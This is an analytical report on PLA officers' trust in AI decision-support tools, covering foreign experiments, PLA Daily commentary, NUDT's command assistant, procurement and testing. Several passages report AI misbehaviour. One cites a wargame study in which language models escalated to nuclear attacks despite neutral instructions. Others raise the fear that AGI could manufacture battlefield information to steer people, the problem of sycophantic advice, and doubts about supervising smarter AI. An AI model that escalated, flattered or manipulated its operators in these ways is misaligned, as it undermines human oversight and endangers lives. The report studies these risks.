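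The results therefore support a limited form of the fear of blind acceptance. Even the cadets followed about one in 12 wrong recommendations when they had enough visual information to check them. The results provide very little evidence about whether officers will reject good advice.

### Israeli personnel and airstrikes

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, is more relevant to that fear. It reports the experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica targeting system. According to the University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants would assess intelligence about a target from either an AI or human analysts, and the researchers would see which source participants deferred to more.

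*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky argues that legal scholars have repeated the fear of rubber-stamping so often that it may become conventional wisdom without evidence, but he also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

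The result supports the Chinese expectation that officers will resist machine advice when the stakes are high. But it doesn't show that they are wrong to resist, since analysts may make fewer errors than the software.

The comparison can't rule out overreliance either. Suppose officers approve 80% of strikes when an analyst recommends them and 70% of the same strikes when an AI does, but only half should be approved. These officers favour the analyst but still approve too many of the AI's recommendations. Comparing the two approval rates shows which source people prefer, but to measure overreliance, researchers also need to know which strikes the officers should have approved.

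According to the abstract, explanations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation of the machine's recommendations. Shereshevsky goes further, writing that more detailed information "eliminated the gap" between the groups. His wording suggests that participants learned more about the evidence behind a target, which is closer to showing a commander the date of an image than a chart of Shapley values.

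This is encouraging for an army that wants officers to use AI, but it doesn't show that they would use it better. A gap can close because people accept more good advice from AI, more bad advice from AI, or less advice from human analysts.

### What carries over to the PLA

Labelling advice as coming from a machine rather than a human made little difference to cadets looking at pictures of aircraft, but it mattered to Israelis deciding whether to approve a strike. The higher stakes may explain the difference between the two studies, though their samples and systems also differed. A PLA officer might accept software's advice on fuel supplies and resist its advice on where to attack, so a single figure for "trust in AI" across the force would mean very little.

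Neither foreign experiment reproduces the conditions of a PLA headquarters. The cadets answered a voluntary survey for a tiny bonus, and their careers did not depend on their answers. A PLA brigade commander may know that his superiors paid for the software and would ask why if he ignored it. That could make him more likely to accept its advice, though a superior who dislikes the software could have the opposite effect. Neither study tested this, but researchers could do so by telling some officers that a senior commander supports the recommendation and telling others nothing.

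National attitudes to AI are a poor substitute for such a test. The West Point cadets reported slightly more trust than the civilians but followed wrong advice less often. So even if Americans generally trust AI less than Chinese people do, as Defense One remarks, Chinese officers may not be more likely to accept bad advice.

Combat experience could also matter. The Israeli military has recently used such systems in war, while the PLA has had no war in which to try them. Chinese officers may be warier of software they have never seen work in combat, or they may trust it more because they have had fewer chances to see it fail. The published evidence isn't enough to tell which effect is stronger.

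The difference between the tasks is another obstacle. Cadets had two possible answers and, in the five easier rounds, could check them against a guide. The brigade commander has to compare plans that depend on the enemy's reaction, and he has no guide to check his choice against. He also has ten minutes instead of ten seconds, which gives him time to question the scout but also to talk himself into the plan he prefers.

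Real danger may also change behaviour, and a countdown in a survey can't produce the same pressure. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct output from their combat system under extreme stress.

The West Point results may also understate the danger of complacency. The advice in that experiment was wrong about half the time, while a PLA system might perform well through years of exercises. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The experiment also gave the cadets no opportunity to make errors of omission.

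The Israeli result on explanations is the most likely to hold for Chinese officers, because officers in any army can weigh advice better when they know what information it is based on. Their freedom to act on that knowledge depends more on their superiors than on the display.

Neither study covers the sycophancy that PLA Daily warned about in June 2026. The West Point researchers randomized the machine's advice, regardless of the cadet's first answer. If a sycophantic model had agreed with every first answer, the cadets would have had no reason to switch, and the researchers would have recorded almost no automation bias.

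## The commander's responsibility and power to overrule

PLA Daily usually answers doubts about machine advice by saying that machines process information and propose options, but the commander makes the final decision because only a person can bear responsibility for war. The newspaper prints this argument increasingly often. It makes clear who may reject a recommendation, but gives the commander little help in deciding whether to reject a particular one.

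### Why a person must decide

In an article of 31 December 2024, PLA Daily argued against replacing human decision-makers with AI, mainly on grounds of accountability, according to *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, a South China Morning Post report reprinted by The Star. PLA Daily argued that a machine, unlike a commander, cannot reflect on its actions or take responsibility for them. It added that even autonomous missile defences typically leave the final decision to human operators so that somebody is accountable.

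This argument holds however good the software is, because a program can't be court-martialed. But it shows only that a person must answer for the decision, and an army could meet that requirement by having an officer sign every recommendation unread. To be responsible in a fuller sense, the officer must know what he is approving and be able to refuse it. Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal, a deputy chief of the Indian army, wants commanders to have enough awareness of the situation, enough time, and the ability to override, abort and intervene, according to *AI cannot provide a moral buffer in war decisions* in The New Indian Express. An operator with a few seconds to stop a missile is able to intervene, but hardly has enough time or awareness of the situation.

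The December article also claims that commanders are more creative than software, because they adapt to events and exploit an enemy's weaknesses, while software works within fixed limits and seldom responds with anything original. Unlike the argument from accountability, this one could become outdated. Three weeks later, PLA Daily itself ran an essay reporting that large language models can offer views of their own that are "not without originality".

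The article presents the commander's decision as a safeguard against errors caused by the black-box nature of AI. This safeguard works only if the commander notices the error, and the AI's opacity makes errors harder to notice.

A 2026 PLA Daily article on competence in command divides the work in much the same way. It assigns fast calculation, pattern recognition and the processing of huge amounts of information to algorithms, while people understand complex situations, judge values and bear the ultimate responsibility. The navy's newspaper, People's Navy, published similar lessons in the article translated as Zhang (2024), *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*. The article was part of a series meant to help naval personnel understand intelligentized warfare and Xi Jinping's call to speed up the development of unmanned combat forces, so sailors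 were taught about AI's limits as part of an effort to get them to adopt it.

### Who plans and who executes

The December article sums up its preferred arrangement as "humans plan and AI executes". This fits a drone flying a route chosen by an officer, but it fits staff software poorly. At the river, the software drafts and ranks the plans, and the commander's soldiers carry one out. The article also endorses having machines suggest actions and people decide, but doesn't treat this as a different arrangement. The difference matters because an officer who approves a machine's plan has to find out what it assumes, which they would already know if they had written it.

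Some Chinese products do the planning too. Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* (2025) describes a PLA exercise that used the Intelligent Precision Strike System, made by the state-owned arms company Norinco. The system sent out drones, modelled the battlefield from their data, tracked targets, planned strikes, passed on firing information and carried out follow-up strikes. A person may have approved each strike, but the system did work that the slogan reserves for humans.

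The PLA literature that Iida reviewed goes further than the slogan and expects "human-machine collaborative decision making" to become normal, with AI and officers complementing each other in command and decision-making. In the Japanese version of his study, Iida adds that unmanned systems are expected to do most of the fighting while people withdraw to the rear to decide strategy and command campaigns. Under this division, a brigade's river crossing could be left largely to machines because it is a tactical matter. PLA Daily insists that the commander make the final decision, which would keep the crossing in his hands. Both ideas count as human control, although the brigade commander's job would be very different under each.

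### Checking a more capable machine

*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, the essay that credited language models with some originality, is by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University's College of Joint Operations. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which PLA Daily's editor describes as on a par with human intelligence. Hu, who held the rank of major general, designed the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system, so he knows military software far better than most essayists.

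Rong and Hu ask whether people could still supervise AI that surpassed them. They cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said he had never seen something less intelligent control something more intelligent. They also cite research teams who think people may be unable to supervise superintelligent AI. They say the question deserves deep reflection but offer no method of supervision.

A commander can sometimes check a plan that he could not have devised. For example, he can compare the weight of his vehicles with a bridge's load limit, or add up the travel times. But he would struggle to check a forecast of the enemy's reaction, particularly if the software usually forecasts better than he does. As the software improves, his disagreement alone becomes weaker evidence that it is wrong.

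A better reason to doubt the software is that it may lack information. Even a capable system can't take account of a scout's report that never reached it. Shinghal gives the example of a system that detects movement and recommends a strike on the assumption that only enemy troops are in the area, although civilians are evacuating. The commander in his example pauses and asks what information the system lacks. A Chinese officer could usefully ask the same question without understanding the network.

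A very capable system might also influence what the officer believes. Rong and Hu warn that AGI could manufacture information about the battlefield, and they cite the historian Yuval Noah Harari's remark that computers don't need killer robots if they can get people to pull the trigger. They expect AGI to reduce miscalculation but fear that better predictions could make leaders overconfident and tempt them into desperate gambles. In either case, a person would still make the final decision, as PLA Daily requires.

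Rong and Hu's hardest question is whether people should keep the authority to fire intelligent weapons. If people keep it, they write, the weapons will deter an enemy much less. They don't explain why, but an enemy might hope to strike before anyone gave approval, or to cut the link between the officer and the weapon. If people hand the authority over, machines will decide who lives and dies. As a warning, the essay cites a wargame study in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks. It credits the study to Cornell University, but the English translator traces it to researchers at Stanford and other American institutions. All five models in the study escalated conflicts, and some used nuclear weapons even when instructed to take a neutral posture.

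Rong and Hu conclude that AI must stay under human control, partly because people might misuse it in moments of passion. The translator finds this a strange argument for human control, since the danger comes from human passion. Their other, sounder reason is that people train AI, so it will always have some bias and need oversight. This shows that oversight is necessary, but whether it is possible is as uncertain at the end of the essay as at the start, and the translator found no visible follow-up in later PLA writing.

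### Authority without a procedure

A limited search found no published PLA procedure for overruling a recommendation and no threshold for doubting one, though secret regulations may exist. PLA writers publicly assert the commander's authority without giving details. The right-hand column below illustrates what a procedure might contain.

| Question | Published PLA writing | What the brigade commander could use |
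|---|---|---|
| When should he doubt the advice? | He should always think critically and keep the final decision | Triggers, such as an image over six hours old or a conflicting report from a scout |
| What should he check? | Assumptions, contrary evidence and the answers of other models | A short list, with the quickest and most important checks first |
| How long does he have? | No time limit | A deadline, and a default plan if he misses it |
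| Who answers for a wrong override? | The commander | An inquiry that judges him on what he could have known |
| Who answers for a wrong acceptance? | The commander, though some authors also blame designers, producers and managers | The same kind of inquiry, with records of how others built and tested the software |

The middle column's entry on checks comes from the June 2026 article on sycophancy, the most practical of these texts. PLA Daily also published general advice on judgment in a May 2021 essay by Liu Yuanyuan on the use of philosophy in command. Liu tells commanders to reconnoitre as thoroughly as they can, weed out false information, and keep checking and changing their decisions. They should follow the facts rather than books or superiors (不唯书、不唯上、只唯实). This would favour calling the scout again, but Liu treats software only as a tool for processing information, and an officer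 with ten minutes can't reconnoitre thoroughly.

The published position is weakest on blame. It makes the commander responsible for everything, but he still can't know which mistake his superiors will forgive. Shinghal writes that a commander who doesn't act on the machine's advice may lose the opportunity and have to explain himself later, while one who acts on it and is wrong has no "moral buffer". An inquiry that looked only at the outcome would punish the brigade commander for bad luck at either crossing. An inquiry into whether he had checked the date of the image and considered the scout's report would give him a reason to do both.

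Engineers have to be more specific. The carrier flight-planning method includes a function that switches between software and human, and the program won't run without a definite condition for switching. Such conditions in simulations are the closest Chinese work comes to a threshold, but they don't bind any commander.

### Speed against review

Chinese authors expect commanders to lack the time for careful review. In the 2021 PLA Daily article on shrinking decision cycles, Li Shihua and two co-authors expect commanders to decide with incomplete information, uncertain boundaries to the fighting and unclear rules of engagement. They also describe AI systems as full of black boxes and warn that giving machines more autonomy increases risk. They do not resolve the conflict between this risk and the time pressure that favours more autonomy.

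Researchers at NUDT built a "digital chief of staff" for battalion commanders that combines language models with live battlefield data. According to DonanımHaber's Turkish report, *Çin, Tayvan simülasyonunda yapay zeka komutanını sınadı*, they compared it with five officers, who averaged 12 years' experience, in a simulated beach landing. The system shortened the decision cycle by 43% and recalled critical information with over 90% accuracy under heavy jamming. Focus, a Ukrainian news outlet, adds that the system detected enemy movement without any sign of reserves and recommended sending reconnaissance units to check for an ambush.

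These figures measure speed and memory rather than the quality of the decisions, and five officers is a tiny sample. The researchers acknowledge that they trained the system only for coastal operations and that it has no reference point when a commander is new or has no record of past decisions. New commanders are likely to need the most help. Software that learns from a commander's past decisions may also reproduce his habits, which would make it less useful as a check on his decisions.

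Suppose the 43% saving excludes the time a commander takes to review the advice. A decision that used to take ten minutes now takes 5.7, so he can spend 4.3 minutes on questions before the process becomes slower than it was without the software. If he needs eight minutes to reach the scout, the process takes 13.7 minutes.

Slower may still be better. As a rough guide, a review is worth the delay if:

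p × d × L > C

Here p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, d is the chance that a review would reveal this, L is the loss the commander would then avoid and C is the expected loss from the delay. If p is 10%, d is 50% and 40 vehicles would be lost if a bridge collapsed, a review saves two vehicles on average, so it is worthwhile if the delay would lose only one. With better software that is wrong 2% of the time, the review saves only 0.4 vehicles on average, and the commander should go ahead without it. The rule slightly favours review because it ignores the chance that a review will lead him to reject good advice.

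In missile defence, a delay may let the missile through, which makes C as large as L. A review is then never worthwhile, since p × d can't exceed one. The rule that the commander decides therefore covers both cases in which he should investigate and cases in which he can only press a button. The rule also becomes harder to apply as software improves, because reviews are worth less while he remains fully responsible for the result.

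A commander can reduce the conflict by approving actions in advance. Before the operation, the brigade commander could order his staff to use the northern bridge, but to go south if the latest image is over six hours old or a scout reports damage. He would then make the difficult judgment while he still had time. Li and his co-authors describe three kinds of intelligent weapon that differ in how much a person decides beforehand. One follows fixed rules, another pursues a commander's intent, and the most autonomous adjusts its own actions to fit a general concept of the operation. A commander who specifies less lets the weapon adapt more, but his approval covers less of what it does. Advance approval also depends on foreseeing what might happen, and Li and his co-authors expect the course of battle to become harder to predict.

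Armies can also limit what machines may do without approval. The software might be allowed to reorder the column or adjust its timings, because an officer can reverse those changes, but need approval to change the crossing. Shinghal wants the law to specify which decisions people may delegate. The clearest Chinese commitment of this kind concerns nuclear weapons. According to The Star, Xi and President Biden agreed in Peru in late 2024 that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use them. The agreement rules out delegating that decision to AI, but a leader could still base it on a false warning from software.

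Under intervention by exception, the machine acts unless a person stops it. This is the fastest arrangement and the hardest for the supervisor. If 40 drones each send him one question every ten minutes and he needs 30 seconds to answer each one, he faces 20 minutes of work in every ten. He will have to ignore half the questions or answer them without thinking. The arrangement could work if the machines sent few questions, but a supervisor with little to do tends to stop paying attention. Rong and Hu present the choice as between people in the loop with full oversight and people out of the loop, which leaves out this middle option and its problems.

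### What counts as too much influence

Speaking for the defence ministry on 11 March 2026, Jiang Bin appeared to set a limit on AI's role. According to the ministry's text, he objected to letting AI "excessively" affect decisions in war (过度影响战争决策) and to giving algorithms power over life and death. He can't have been objecting to all influence, since decision-support software exists to influence decisions, but he didn't say how much is excessive. Counting how many recommendations a commander follows would not show whether the influence is excessive, because one who follows nine out of ten may have surrendered his judgment or may have good software.

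Jiang was answering a question about the United States. He mostly condemned what he accused Washington of doing, such as using AI to violate other countries' sovereignty, rather than setting rules for the PLA's own headquarters. Like PLA Daily, he argued from accountability, though the newspaper's December 2024 article was also concerned with making command more effective.

The ministry published the statement in Chinese and English. Both versions say that people must take the lead in military uses of AI, but only the English adds that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. Foreign readers therefore received a firmer promise than Chinese ones, though the translator may simply have added a phrase that China often uses in diplomacy. Even the English version would not clearly cover the brigade commander's software, because a program that ranks river crossings isn't a weapon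 system.

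## Proposed changes to interfaces, training and testing

Making commanders more willing to accept a machine's advice helps those who tend to reject good advice but harms those who tend to follow bad advice. Chinese authors propose remedies for both problems, but they seldom say which one a proposal is meant to correct, and they have published almost no trials with officers. The table sorts the main remedies by the problem each could correct. "None found" means that a limited search found nothing, so a proposal or trial may still exist.

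| Remedy | Failure it could correct | Chinese proposal | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several ranked options | Accepting the only plan on the screen | Research on plan recommendation | None found with officers |
| Stated confidence | Trusting every answer equally | None found | None found |
| Visible sources | Rejecting sound advice, or accepting advice based on old data | PLA Daily's June 2026 article on sycophancy | None found |
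| Warnings about unfamiliar conditions | Trusting software outside the conditions it was built for | None found, though NUDT's assistant flags missing information | Simulated landing with five experts, for the NUDT assistant |
| A second model that objects | Accepting a flawed plan | The June article asks for cross-checks between models | None found |
| Adjustable autonomy | Having too many decisions for the time available | Carrier flight planning | Simulation |
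| Technical education and joint exercises | Both rejection and blind acceptance | PLA Daily reports on training | Under way, mostly against simulated enemies |
| Drills with faulty advice | Accepting bad advice | None found | None found |
| Practice without the machine | Losing the skill to judge advice | None found | None found |
| Standards, shared datasets and staged trials | Rejecting software for lack of evidence | Journal articles and, in general terms, Xi Jinping | Laboratory and simulation |

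### Interfaces

Three plans can still leave a commander with only one real choice if they all depend on the same thing. If the software offered a brigade commander three timetables for crossing the same bridge, for example, damage to the bridge would ruin all of them. He needs at least one plan that would still work if the others failed, even if it scores lower.

Language models can easily produce such lists. In *Research on Swarm Operations Decision-Making based on Large Language Models*, Zou, Ding and colleagues, from Zhejiang University and AVIC's Chengdu aircraft design institute, present a framework that turns a battlefield situation into text, gives it to a general-purpose model such as GPT or DeepSeek, and converts the answer into orders for a group of platforms. They list explainable output as one of the framework's strengths. Their abstract reports comparisons with other algorithms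 in simulation but none involving a human reader, so "explainable" may mean only that the output is in words.

Seeing the system's sources would help the brigade commander more than fluent prose would. A team at Xi'an Technological University plans to improve its planning system with a better form of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers, according to GMT8 Press. A display could list those documents with their dates. The commander would then see that the newest image of the bridge was two days old, though he still wouldn't know whether the model had interpreted it correctly.

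The same team promises "trusted enhancement of humans in the loop", which GMT8 Press does not explain. The phrase could mean that the software will give people better reasons to trust it, or that it will weight their corrections by reliability. It could also mean simply that people will trust the software more, which would not help if its advice were bad.

Software can warn of unfamiliar conditions by measuring how far a new case lies from the training examples, or by comparing several separately trained models and raising an alarm when their answers diverge. Both methods produce false alarms. Suppose 5% of cases are unfamiliar, and the software flags 80% of those and 10% of the ordinary ones. Out of 1,000 cases, it flags 40 unfamiliar ones and 95 ordinary ones, so about 70% of its warnings are false. A commander who sees many false warnings may stop reading any of them.

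A second model that generates objections to every plan has a similar weakness. If 20 plans in 100 are bad and all 100 receive objections, the commander cannot tell which plans are bad from the presence of an objection alone. He has to read each objection and decide whether it is a good one, which takes time and some of the judgment the software was supposed to supply.

Adjustable autonomy lets the commander or the software change how much the machine does without approval. Human involvement is a recognized topic in this research. *Review of Military Applications of Foundation Model Technology* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2024), from the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, lists "human in the loop" among its keywords. The carrier flight-planning method described earlier goes further by including a working switch between software and human control.

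Researchers at the police university have also worked on a different failure, in which the machine misinterprets the officer's request. In *Aiwu Large Model+*, Cui, Gao and colleagues describe a command assistant and report that it did well at handling several forms of input and at understanding military terms in particular tasks. Misinterpretation matters for trust because the model can give a clear, well-sourced answer to a question the commander never asked. Having the software restate the request before answering would be a useful safeguard.

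### The NUDT assistant

NUDT's assistant for battalion commanders, the "digital chief of staff" described earlier, answers the commander's questions, as most decision-support software does, but also points out questions that nobody has answered. Bo Huang led the research, which appeared on 12 March 2026 in the journal *Command Control and Simulation*, according to CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026).

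The assistant looks for "critical information requirements", the unknowns on which a mission depends. The idea resembles one in American doctrine, which Chen Yen-ming (2026), a commander in Taiwan's navy, explains in *Discussing U.S. Military Knowledge Management*. He argues that commanders lose judgment when they have too much information, so a headquarters should identify the few things that matter most and keep information on them up to date. At the river, the condition of the northern bridge would be near the top of the list, and the software could show that nobody had confirmed it for two days.

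The five experts who competed with the system in the simulated landing had experience researching amphibious warfare. La República's *China prueba una IA militar que toma decisiones en combate más rápido* (2026) reports that during the landing, the system detected an enemy armoured battalion on the move, compared this with military doctrine and found that it had no information about the enemy's reserves. Hidden reserves could have meant an ambush.

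News outlets disagree about what happened next. Digi24's Romanian article *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani* reports that the system recommended sending reconnaissance units, while La República reports that the system assigned them itself. A commander can refuse a recommendation, but if the system gave the order, it made the kind of decision that PLA Daily reserves for people.

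Digi24 adds that the system keeps every suggestion in line with established military procedures. This should make the advice easier for officers to check, because they know the procedures, but it may also make bad advice easier to accept. An enemy who has studied Chinese doctrine could place reserves where that doctrine does not call for a search, and the commander might accept a plan that misses them because it follows familiar procedures.

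Two reports give different comparisons for the headline figure of 43%. CW Pakistan says the system let the command team act 43% faster "than before", which compares a team using the software with a team without it. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* gives the comparison as "than experienced commanders", which compares the software with people. Only the first comparison would show what a headquarters gains by using the software.

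The meaning of the 43% figure is also uncertain. The earlier calculation was based on a 43% cut in decision time, from ten minutes to 5.7. If the software instead raises the speed of decisions by 43%, a ten-minute decision takes about 7.0 minutes (10 / 1.43), and the commander at the river has only 3.0 minutes left for questions.

The accuracy figure is also unclear. CW Pakistan reports that the system recalled vital data under jamming with over 90% accuracy, while The Defense Post describes the figure as accuracy in identifying relevant information. These are different abilities, since a system could recall every report it received and still fail to identify the relevant ones. Neither outlet gives the number of items or the experts' score, though CW Pakistan says that human commanders could not match the system.

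None of these accounts reports a measure of trust or a count of overrides. They don't say whether the experts agreed with the system's suggestions or rejected any, whether they did better when they rejected them, or how often the system flagged gaps that turned out not to matter. Even a perfect result would have meant little with so few people. If each of the five had received one bad recommendation and rejected it, the true rate of blind acceptance among such officers could still be as high as 45%, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

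A better trial would give one scenario to perhaps 60 officers, half of them with the assistant, and include a gap that the assistant misses. If the officers with the assistant found that gap less often than the others, the software would be causing errors of omission. A tool that lists unknowns carries this risk because a short list can look complete.

Besides lacking a reference point for new commanders, the system depends heavily on historical data and may perform poorly in unprecedented situations, according to La República. Focus adds that nobody has tested it in cities or mountains. A warning about unfamiliar conditions would therefore help, but the accounts don't mention one.

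It is also unclear whether any battalion uses the system. The South China Morning Post headlined its story *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone*. CW Pakistan reports that the researchers have built the system into a command platform capable of supporting battalion operations, but this does not show that a battalion relies on it. One reason for caution is that Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* disputes the Post's account of an earlier paper in the same journal. That earlier story claimed that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models, and Baidu's shares fell 11.5% on the next trading day.

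### What the PLA has asked suppliers for

Purchasing documents are a useful check on these proposals because they record what military units wanted to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a CSET study by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), draws on more than 9,000 AI-related tenders that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. It describes requests for decision-support systems that would forecast world events, allocate resources, set military objectives and coordinate operations. At least one request was for a system to help operational commanders plan responses to major events.

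None of the reported tenders requires explanations of recommendations, confidence figures or a way to override the machine. The closest examples concern other tasks. Some units wanted pictures of network traffic so that human operators could spot anomalies and make better-informed decisions. Another tender called for "online feedback on human or agent scheduling", which might let a person correct the software but could equally refer to data for training it. A third required several AI models to work together on video, images, speech and text. This would combine the models' abilities rather than have one model look for faults in another's plan, as a critic does.

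One system was to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. An officer who divided his attention equally among 80 aircraft would have 7.5 seconds per aircraft every ten minutes. The buyer must therefore have expected the software to make most of the decisions. A sensible design would specify which decisions the software had to refer to the officer.

The PLA can write precise requirements. Some tenders for cameras required an "erroneous capture rate" below one in ten million and up to 97% accuracy in identifying a face turned 60 degrees to the side. A request for software to detect deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings, required four detection models and three benchmark datasets. A similar requirement for planning software might be that plans with a stated confidence of 80% succeed in 75 to 85% of test runs. This would be no harder to write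 than the other requirements, but testing it would take much more work.

Still, the absence of such requests from the study is weak evidence that the PLA doesn't want them. Probasco and colleagues did not set out to count explanation or override functions, or to count tenders by task or technique. They reviewed a large subset of the documents by hand and largely set aside those on education and training, where requests for drills with faulty advice would most likely appear. They had no access to classified tenders. They also don't cite individual tenders, which are sensitive and no longer online, so other researchers can't easily search the same documents for these functions.

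Many of the contracts were small and gave suppliers only three to six months. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA was experimenting and building prototypes. A unit that wants a quick prototype may leave the interface for later. This could be a mistake, because a supplier that doesn't record the source and date of each input from the start will find it hard to display them afterwards.

Later purchases may relate more directly to command. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), an agency story reworked by the website ChinaTechNews, covers a report by two committees of the US House of Representatives. The committees cite procurement records in which the PLA sought servers to run models including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. Such records can show which models the PLA wants to run, but they contain little information about what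 officers will see on their screens.

### Training

Chinese military newspapers urge officers to learn more about AI, mainly so that they will use it. In the October 2026 PLA Daily article *用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战*, Zhang, Li and Mao describe a Rocket Force brigade that upgraded its training simulator with AI. In an accompanying comment, Zhang compares AI to firearms replacing blades and concludes that Chinese soldiers must master AI, but he doesn't discuss what they should do when it is wrong.

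Horowitz and Kahn concluded from their survey that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. If so, a short course aimed only at promoting adoption could make officers less cautious. The brigade commander would gain more from learning how his own planning software fails, for example by treating an old image as current, than from a general lecture on neural networks.

The Rocket Force exercise shows the PLA's progress in making drills realistic. The commander learns that an unidentified aircraft is approaching at a height of 1,000 metres and orders his troops to jam it. The exercise controllers then announce that the jamming has failed, and the target closes from five kilometres to one. Meanwhile, real troops at a distant position carry out the orders, and the system keeps correcting a weapon's aim for wind, humidity and the target's movement. The brigade's leaders describe the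 simulated enemy as an "intelligent blue force" that can suppress and outwit the trainees.

AI plays the opponent in this exercise and gives the crew aiming data, but nobody has to decide whether to believe a recommendation. The controllers could easily add such a test. They already surprise the commander with failed jamming, so they could also feed his software a false wind reading or an outdated position and see whether anyone notices.

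The brigade's scoring system might give a lower score to the officer who did notice. It analyses training data to show which teams reacted slowly and which steps lacked coordination, replacing marks that instructors gave partly by impression. The brigade had also worried that its older simulations felt like a video game and lacked the tension of a battlefield where soldiers must not hesitate. Speed is the right measure against an incoming drone, but if an army scored planning exercises the same way, a commander who spent two minutes calling his scout would be marked as slow.

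The system does give trainees useful feedback, and a company commander told Zhang and colleagues that it made his weaknesses clear. Another PLA Daily article, *用AI思维促进实战实训* (解放军报, 2026), opens with a fighter pilot who finishes a difficult manoeuvre in a simulator and immediately sees his flight data and a tactical assessment. The same equipment could show officers which of their overrides helped and which did harm. Officers rarely get this information in real operations, and they can't learn to override well without it.

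Drills with faulty advice need careful design because they also teach officers how often to expect mistakes. Suppose the real software is wrong 2% of the time, but instructors make it wrong 20% of the time to give trainees enough practice. Suppose also that a scout's report contradicts a recommendation, and that such a report is five times as likely when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right.

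| | In the drill | In the field |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a recommendation is wrong | 20% | 2% |
| Odds before the scout's report | 0.25 | 0.020 |
| Odds after the report (five times higher) | 1.25 | 0.102 |
| Chance that it is wrong after the report | 56% | 9% |

If the officer has two options and wrongly accepting advice is as serious as wrongly rejecting it, he should override the system in the drill and accept its advice in the field. If he keeps overriding it in the field, he will reject good advice, which is the other failure that Chinese authors fear. Instructors could reduce this risk by telling trainees about the extra errors planted in the drill, and by teaching them what to check instead of how often to reject advice.

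An officer who regularly plans crossings without the software is more likely to notice when its plan makes no sense, and he can carry on if jamming cuts him off from it. The army can also use his unaided results as a baseline for judging the software. This practice takes up training time, and a commander who can't plan well alone will probably produce some poor exercises.

### Testing

Commanders also need evidence about the software itself. Bresnick found many complaints in Chinese journals about missing standards and the difficulty of testing software for war. Varma (2026) reports in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* that Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session on 30 July 2026 that the PLA should conduct rigorous combat-oriented tests and evaluation. Xi was speaking about military modernization as a whole, and Varma's report doesn't mention tests of whether officers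 use AI advice well.

Shared datasets would let the PLA compare suppliers on the same problems. The request for three deepfake benchmarks suggests that some buyers understand this. Deepfakes are easier to benchmark than military plans, because an evaluator who made a fake video knows that it is fake. A benchmark for river crossings needs agreed answers about which plan was best, and experts may disagree. Suppliers may also tune their software to a benchmark they have seen, so evaluators would have to keep some of the problems secret.

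Staged trials could build up evidence while limiting the damage from failures. The South China Morning Post describes an early stage at the Joint Operations College of the National Defense University in Shijiazhuang, where a team led by senior engineer Jia Chenxing created a "virtual commander" that imitates a human one, including his flaws. The team gave it supreme command in large computer wargames involving all branches of the PLA and confines it to the laboratory. This is a safe way to see how an AI commander behaves, but no superior officer can overrule the AI when it holds the highest authority.

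Live exercises would be a natural next stage after the NUDT simulation. At first, the software could run during exercises without showing commanders its advice, while staff record its recommendations and later compare them with events. This would build the track record that peacetime software lacks. Evaluators could then show the advice to some headquarters and withhold it from others.

For comparison, researchers on an American project at Stanford University (2026) flight-tested AI assistants for pilots in phases. One of them, Mykel Kochenderfer, described each phase as "baby steps" towards the confidence needed to deploy such assistants. They have used feedback from the flights to build a new version that talks to pilots. They are still analysing the results, so the project shows how staged testing can work but not yet whether it produces well-judged trust.

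Testing of this kind takes longer than many PLA contracts allow. To be 95% confident that software fails in fewer than 2% of one type of crossing, evaluators need 149 crossings without a failure, because 0.98 to the power of 149 is just under 0.05. Over six months, that is almost six crossings a week. Unlike a simulator, a brigade headquarters could not run them all in a day. If the supplier then retrains the model, evaluators can't assume that the old result still applies, so frequent updates may give commanders better software with less evidence that it is reliable.

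### When remedies conflict

Explanations reduced aversion to machine advice in the Israeli experiments. However, they can improve decisions on average and still increase losses. Suppose the software recommends the northern bridge 100 times and the bridge is sound in 80 of those cases. The invented figures below compare a commander who sees only the recommendation with one who also reads a persuasive explanation.

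| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts when the bridge is sound | 60 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Accepts when the bridge is damaged | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Right decisions | 72 | 80 |
| Needless detours | 20 | 4 |
| Columns lost | 8 | 16 |

The commander with the explanation makes eight more right decisions but loses twice as many columns. If losing a column is 20 times as bad as a needless detour, his total loss rises from the equivalent of 180 detours to 324. He would still score higher on a test that counted only right decisions. To avoid this result, an army should prefer explanations that expose faults, for example by giving the date of an image, over those that merely make a recommendation sound reasonable.

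Checks also use up the time that the software saves. Suppose the brigade commander spends one minute comparing a second plan, one minute reading the sources and two minutes weighing an objection generated by another model. If the software cuts his ten-minute decision to 5.7 minutes, the checks bring it to 9.7, which still saves him a little time. If the software cuts it only to 7.0 minutes, the checks bring it to 11.0, which is slower than deciding without the software. Whether a headquarters can make these checks and still save time therefore depends on which of the two readings of NUDT's 43% is correct.

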